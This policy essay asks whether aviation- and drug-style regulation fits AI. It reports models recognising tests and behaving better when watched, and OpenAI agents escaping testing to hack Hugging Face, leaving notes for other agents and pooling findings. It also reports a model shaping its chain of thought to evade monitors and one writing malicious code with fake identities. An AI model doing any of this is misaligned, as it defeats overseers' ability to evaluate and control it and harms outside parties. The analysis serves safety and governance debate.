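AI models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Forkast reports that the independent evaluator Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour therefore "do not provide substantial evidence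 about the model's alignment or misalignment".

How much misbehaviour this hides depends on which tests a model recognises. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 41% of tests at random, the testers still see a rate of about 6%. But if it recognises mainly the tests with the strongest incentive to cheat, they may see almost no violations. Astra's true recognition rate could also be higher than 41%, because it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

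One of OpenAI's tests shows how hard the results are to interpret. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very difficult task would go beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, and 0% for Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the break-in, did not find such improvements encouraging, taking them as a sign that OpenAI had fixed specific problems without removing the underlying cause.

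The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then ran its own simulation of the summer's incidents. Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities to get the code into an open-source project. The institute cautioned that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, so it might have behaved better in the real world. That is possible, but in earlier incidents other companies' models broke the rules in parts of the real world that they had wrongly described as simulated.

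OpenAI also monitors models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write down while working. It found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The best response to these problems is to measure the product in use, which is how Volkswagen was exposed. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that monitoring based only on actions works better for Astra than for the older model. Monitoring customers' use can correct a misleading test, but only after the company has released the model, a decision the test was supposed to inform.

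### Harm that can be traced to a firm

Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July. Booth notes that no law required OpenAI to tell anyone.

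Once OpenAI came forward, the records were very detailed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents over roughly four and a half days. Few car accidents leave evidence that good. But the party that caused the harm held much of the evidence, and a criminal running an open-weight model could choose not to keep any records. Investigators also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which would be less useful with a model like Astra.

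Harm from an ordinary product such as an AI scribe may be harder to trace to one company than the harm from this attack, because several firms could have contributed to the same wrong note.

### Harm small enough to pay for

Large companies could pay for most of the harm AI has done so far, and Booth describes the immediate consequences of the Hugging Face attack as limited. A similar attack on a power grid could cost far more. Trout estimated that private insurers might cover at most roughly $20 billion, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed much of the population.

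Nuclear power fails this condition too, and governments allowed it anyway. They limited operators' liability and relied on a strict regulator that could shut a plant. AI developers in the United States do not face such a regulator, so the nuclear example supports limiting their liability only if they are also placed under one.

### Accidents frequent enough to learn from

AI has plenty of small failures and near misses. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models escaped internal testing and hacked companies. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

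Other AI companies can learn from such incidents only if they hear about them. According to Booth, laws in California and New York require large developers to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. In aviation, a similar rule would exclude most near misses. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature first passed would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty depends on how regulators define "serious incident".

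AI developers can recreate an incident and test a new model on it thousands of times, which is an advantage over aircraft makers. But a model that passes may have learned to avoid only that mistake. There has also been no AI catastrophe, so the AI industry has to learn from near misses, whereas other industries learned from disasters. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", because governments may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait.

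### Danger that begins only at sale

A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training. On 12 May an agent used a system meant only for downloading software to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent used the same system to reach the internet. Approval before sale would not have prevented any of this, and even a review before internal use would have missed the first breaches.

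The July attack also happened during a safety test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards they needed, and had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. A law that required more tests of this kind could therefore increase the danger unless it also required better containment.

Booth wrote in July that no law governed the security of models inside the companies that build them. Companies may also have less incentive to be careful with internal models, since these have no customers to lose and outsiders such as Hugging Face can bear much of the harm.

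This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because some older regimes also begin before sale. The FDA reviews animal studies before a company gives a new drug to volunteers, and a nuclear plant needs a licence before it operates. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition asks for mandatory independent examination of models before both internal and external use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting earlier still. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval, as they would for a rocket launch or some dangerous biological experiments.

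OpenAI has adopted part of this approach voluntarily. A model like Astra must now pass alignment tests before employees can use it as a coding agent, and monitors can alert staff to stop it. OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards.

### A maker that can recall the product

The developer of a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, can withdraw it by switching it off, whereas the FDA had to track down Elixir Sulfanilamide bottle by bottle. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East. The Cato Institute reports that one of them, Fable, returned weeks later with new safeguards.

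Nobody can recall an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model a few weeks after Anthropic's withdrawal, and anyone who downloaded them can keep using them. In August 2026 OpenAI expected that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as the models that attacked Hugging Face. If that is right, an ability that one developer withdraws as too dangerous could soon be permanently available from another.

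An advantage of open-weight models is that the developer can't change a downloaded copy, so a hospital can test one version and keep using exactly that version for years. Researchers can also examine the model without the developer's permission.

### Deliberate misuse

Aircraft certification and drug trials mainly address accidental harm. AI safety also has to deal with attackers, who can respond to a safety measure by attacking somewhere else or sooner.

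*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both use AI to search the bank's software for flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. Under **staged access**, the bank gets the AI first. Its effort during this head start depends on how much of the harm from a breach it would have to pay for.

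Making the bank pay for all the harm is not always best, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws faster will hurry too. Suppose greater liability leads the bank to spend another $3 million on repairs. This would prevent $4 million of harm if the attacker carried on as before, but only $2 million if the attacker speeds up, which is less than the repairs cost.

A longer head start reduces this problem because the bank can make repairs before the attacker has the AI. In Gans's model, full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But delay keeps a useful AI from everyone else, so a shorter head start with partial liability can be better. Depending on how the protection from a head start compares with the loss from delay, the best policy can be to withhold the AI, stage access to it or release it immediately. If AI makes both the bank and the attacker better at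 finding flaws, staged access is best in more cases, though the best head start is not necessarily longer.

These results apply when the bank's initial exposure to attack is small. The liability also falls on the bank rather than the AI's developer, so the results do not settle whether a developer should pay for its customers' crimes.

Anthropic tried staged access in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a group of mostly large American companies early use of Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of the participants with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's rules excluded. Relative to the excluded companies, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

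Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, because companies disclosed more flaws. The number exploited did not change. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws whether a company discloses 1,000 or 2,500, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%. The study is therefore good evidence that disclosure did little harm, but weaker evidence that it prevented attacks. Anthropic also chose the participants, and Mosk could not see whether users installed the repairs.

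Critics say staged access leaves out too many defenders. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that attackers can get capable models elsewhere while defenders outside the chosen group go without. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. Mosk's results slightly weaken the first objection, because independent researchers who had searched the participants' software moved much of their effort to other companies' products, which gave those companies some help too.

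OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.5. According to an article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, the company released the model to all customers with safeguards against hacking, and relaxed those safeguards for security workers who verified their identity. This reaches more defenders, but attackers get the model at the same time, so the approach depends more on the safeguards.

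Proposals also conflict on who should pay when a customer misuses a model. *Principles for Product Liability With Application to AI* would make the seller pay when the damage to others far exceeds what the criminal could afford, as with a gun maker after a mass shooting. (American law currently protects gun makers from most such claims.) Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead protect developers from liability for customers' misuse if they voluntarily get certified by a government-supervised private body. The first proposal gives developers a reason to check their customers, but could lead them to refuse legitimate ones. Under the second, safety would depend on how strict the certifiers were, and developers would have a reason to look for a lenient one.

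### Many products resting on one model

Suppose 1,000 clinics use AI scribes, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about 10 clinics have a failure on any given day, and an insurer can plan for that. If all the scribes use the same model and fail together, there are no failures on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day all 1,000 clinics have one. The average is the same, but the insurer could go bankrupt, and a clinic can't solve the problem by switching to a neighbour's scribe.

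Such **correlated failure** is partly an externality. A clinic that chooses the most popular model may be choosing sensibly for itself, but it adds to the damage if that model fails, and other people bear most of that damage.

Anthropic withdrew its models in June because of a government order. The Cato Institute writes that this kind of uncertainty can disrupt businesses worldwide that rely on the products. The withdrawal gives some idea of how dependent businesses have become on one model, but it is not evidence of a shared defect.

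Developers can have suppliers in common too. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), a critical article in Blaze Media, reports that some of the fake networks that the contractor Irregular builds for AI models to practise hacking turned out to be connected to the real internet. This affected tests for several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivals whose safety tests appear separate may therefore rely on the same contractor to get them right.

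Even copies of one model can stop being independent. In the Hugging Face attack, agents working on separate tasks found one another through shared software and pooled their findings. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models.

Aviation has faced the risk of correlated failure for decades, since thousands of aircraft share a design and regulators sometimes ground them all. A shared design also means that one repair can protect everyone. Using several different AI models would make a simultaneous failure less likely, but regulators and customers would have more models to check. The extra checking is probably worthwhile for hospitals and power grids, which need a backup, but harder to justify for a shopping assistant.

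### Should AI models need approval before release?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the FDA's review of medicines. The order President Trump signed in June instead created a framework for government vetting (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). Participation is officially voluntary.

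AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues for approval mainly by extending to AI Kapczynski's point about medicines, that companies produce more evidence about a product if they need it to sell the product. A company that cannot sell without approval also has a strong reason to comply, whereas a rich technology company can treat fines as a normal expense. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval regime would be legally sound in the United States, and proposes that developers make a case for a model's safety before they begin building it.

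In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) rejects the comparison with medicines, arguing that AI models are information products, more like software or speech, and that the United States has long rejected government approval before publication. This objection is reasonable for a chatbot that expresses opinions, but much less convincing for an agent that breaks into another company's servers.

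Castro also warns about delay, noting that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Even a much shorter review could be a problem for AI. If it took six months and open-weight models were three months behind, people could download an equally capable model before the review ended. The review would then do little about misuse beyond giving defenders a head start, though it could still prevent accidents with the reviewed model.

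Castro also objects that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. Events since then make this worry more credible. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a report that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. In June the government used export controls against Anthropic's newer models, and the Cato Institute says the government justified them with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Cato opposes drug-style approval but thinks this informal system may be worse, because a formal one would at least include public reasons and a way to appeal. The abuse Cato describes is therefore as much a reason for clear legislation as for leaving developers alone. A Senate draft would give the government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

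The tests are the most serious difficulty. Requiring approval stopped drug companies from gaining by skipping trials, and it could stop AI companies from skipping evaluations. But if Apollo is right about Astra, a developer could run every required test honestly and the regulator would still learn little about how the model behaves in use. Making sales depend on the test results would also give developers a stronger reason to train models to pass them.

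Approving a finished model as "safe" therefore seems unsuitable for now. A regulator could more easily check a developer's containment, monitoring and records, starting before training and continuing after release. This would resemble licensing a nuclear plant more than approving a drug. Drug-style approval makes more sense for a product with a narrow purpose, such as an AI scribe, if its maker has to repeat the tests when the underlying model changes.

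### Where AI is easier to govern

In some ways, regulators have an easier job with AI because there are few frontier developers. A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act said the bill would focus on only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The FAA can examine Boeing closely for the same reason. But this advantage applies only to overseeing the companies that train the models, not the thousands that build products with them.

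The developer of a hosted model can also log what the model does for every customer, whereas a drug company usually hears about a side effect only if a doctor or patient reports it. The logs could reveal a rare problem early, but they contain private conversations, and regulators can use them only if the developer keeps them and is required to hand them over.

An AI developer can also make repairs quickly, by adding a filter for all users without waiting for them to install it. In contrast, people were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j three years after its repair. But a bad update can spread just as fast, as one from CrowdStrike did.

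Compared with the older industries, AI meets the eight conditions as follows:

| Condition | Aviation | Medicines | Ordinary software | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defined use | Yes | Yes, though doctors may prescribe for other uses | Often | For some products, but not general-purpose models |
| A design that stays fixed after testing | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | Possible for downloaded models, rare for hosted products |
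| The same behaviour in tests and in use | Mostly | Mostly, if patients are similar | Usually, under the same conditions | Doubtful for the most capable models |
| Harm that can be traced to a firm | Usually | Hard if the illness is common | Often hard | Easier if the developer keeps logs; hard in a supply chain or with open-weight models |
| Harm small enough to pay for | Usually | Usually, for a large company | Often, but contracts leave most of it with customers | Mostly so far, but not in a catastrophe |
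| Accidents frequent enough to learn from | Few crashes, many near misses | Yes for common side effects, slowly for rare ones | Yes | Yes for small failures, no for catastrophes |
| Danger that begins only at sale | Mostly | No, but the FDA oversees trials | Mostly | No |
| A maker that can recall the product | Yes, and regulators can ground aircraft | Yes, except for doses already taken | Partly, if users install updates | Yes for hosted models, no for open-weight ones |
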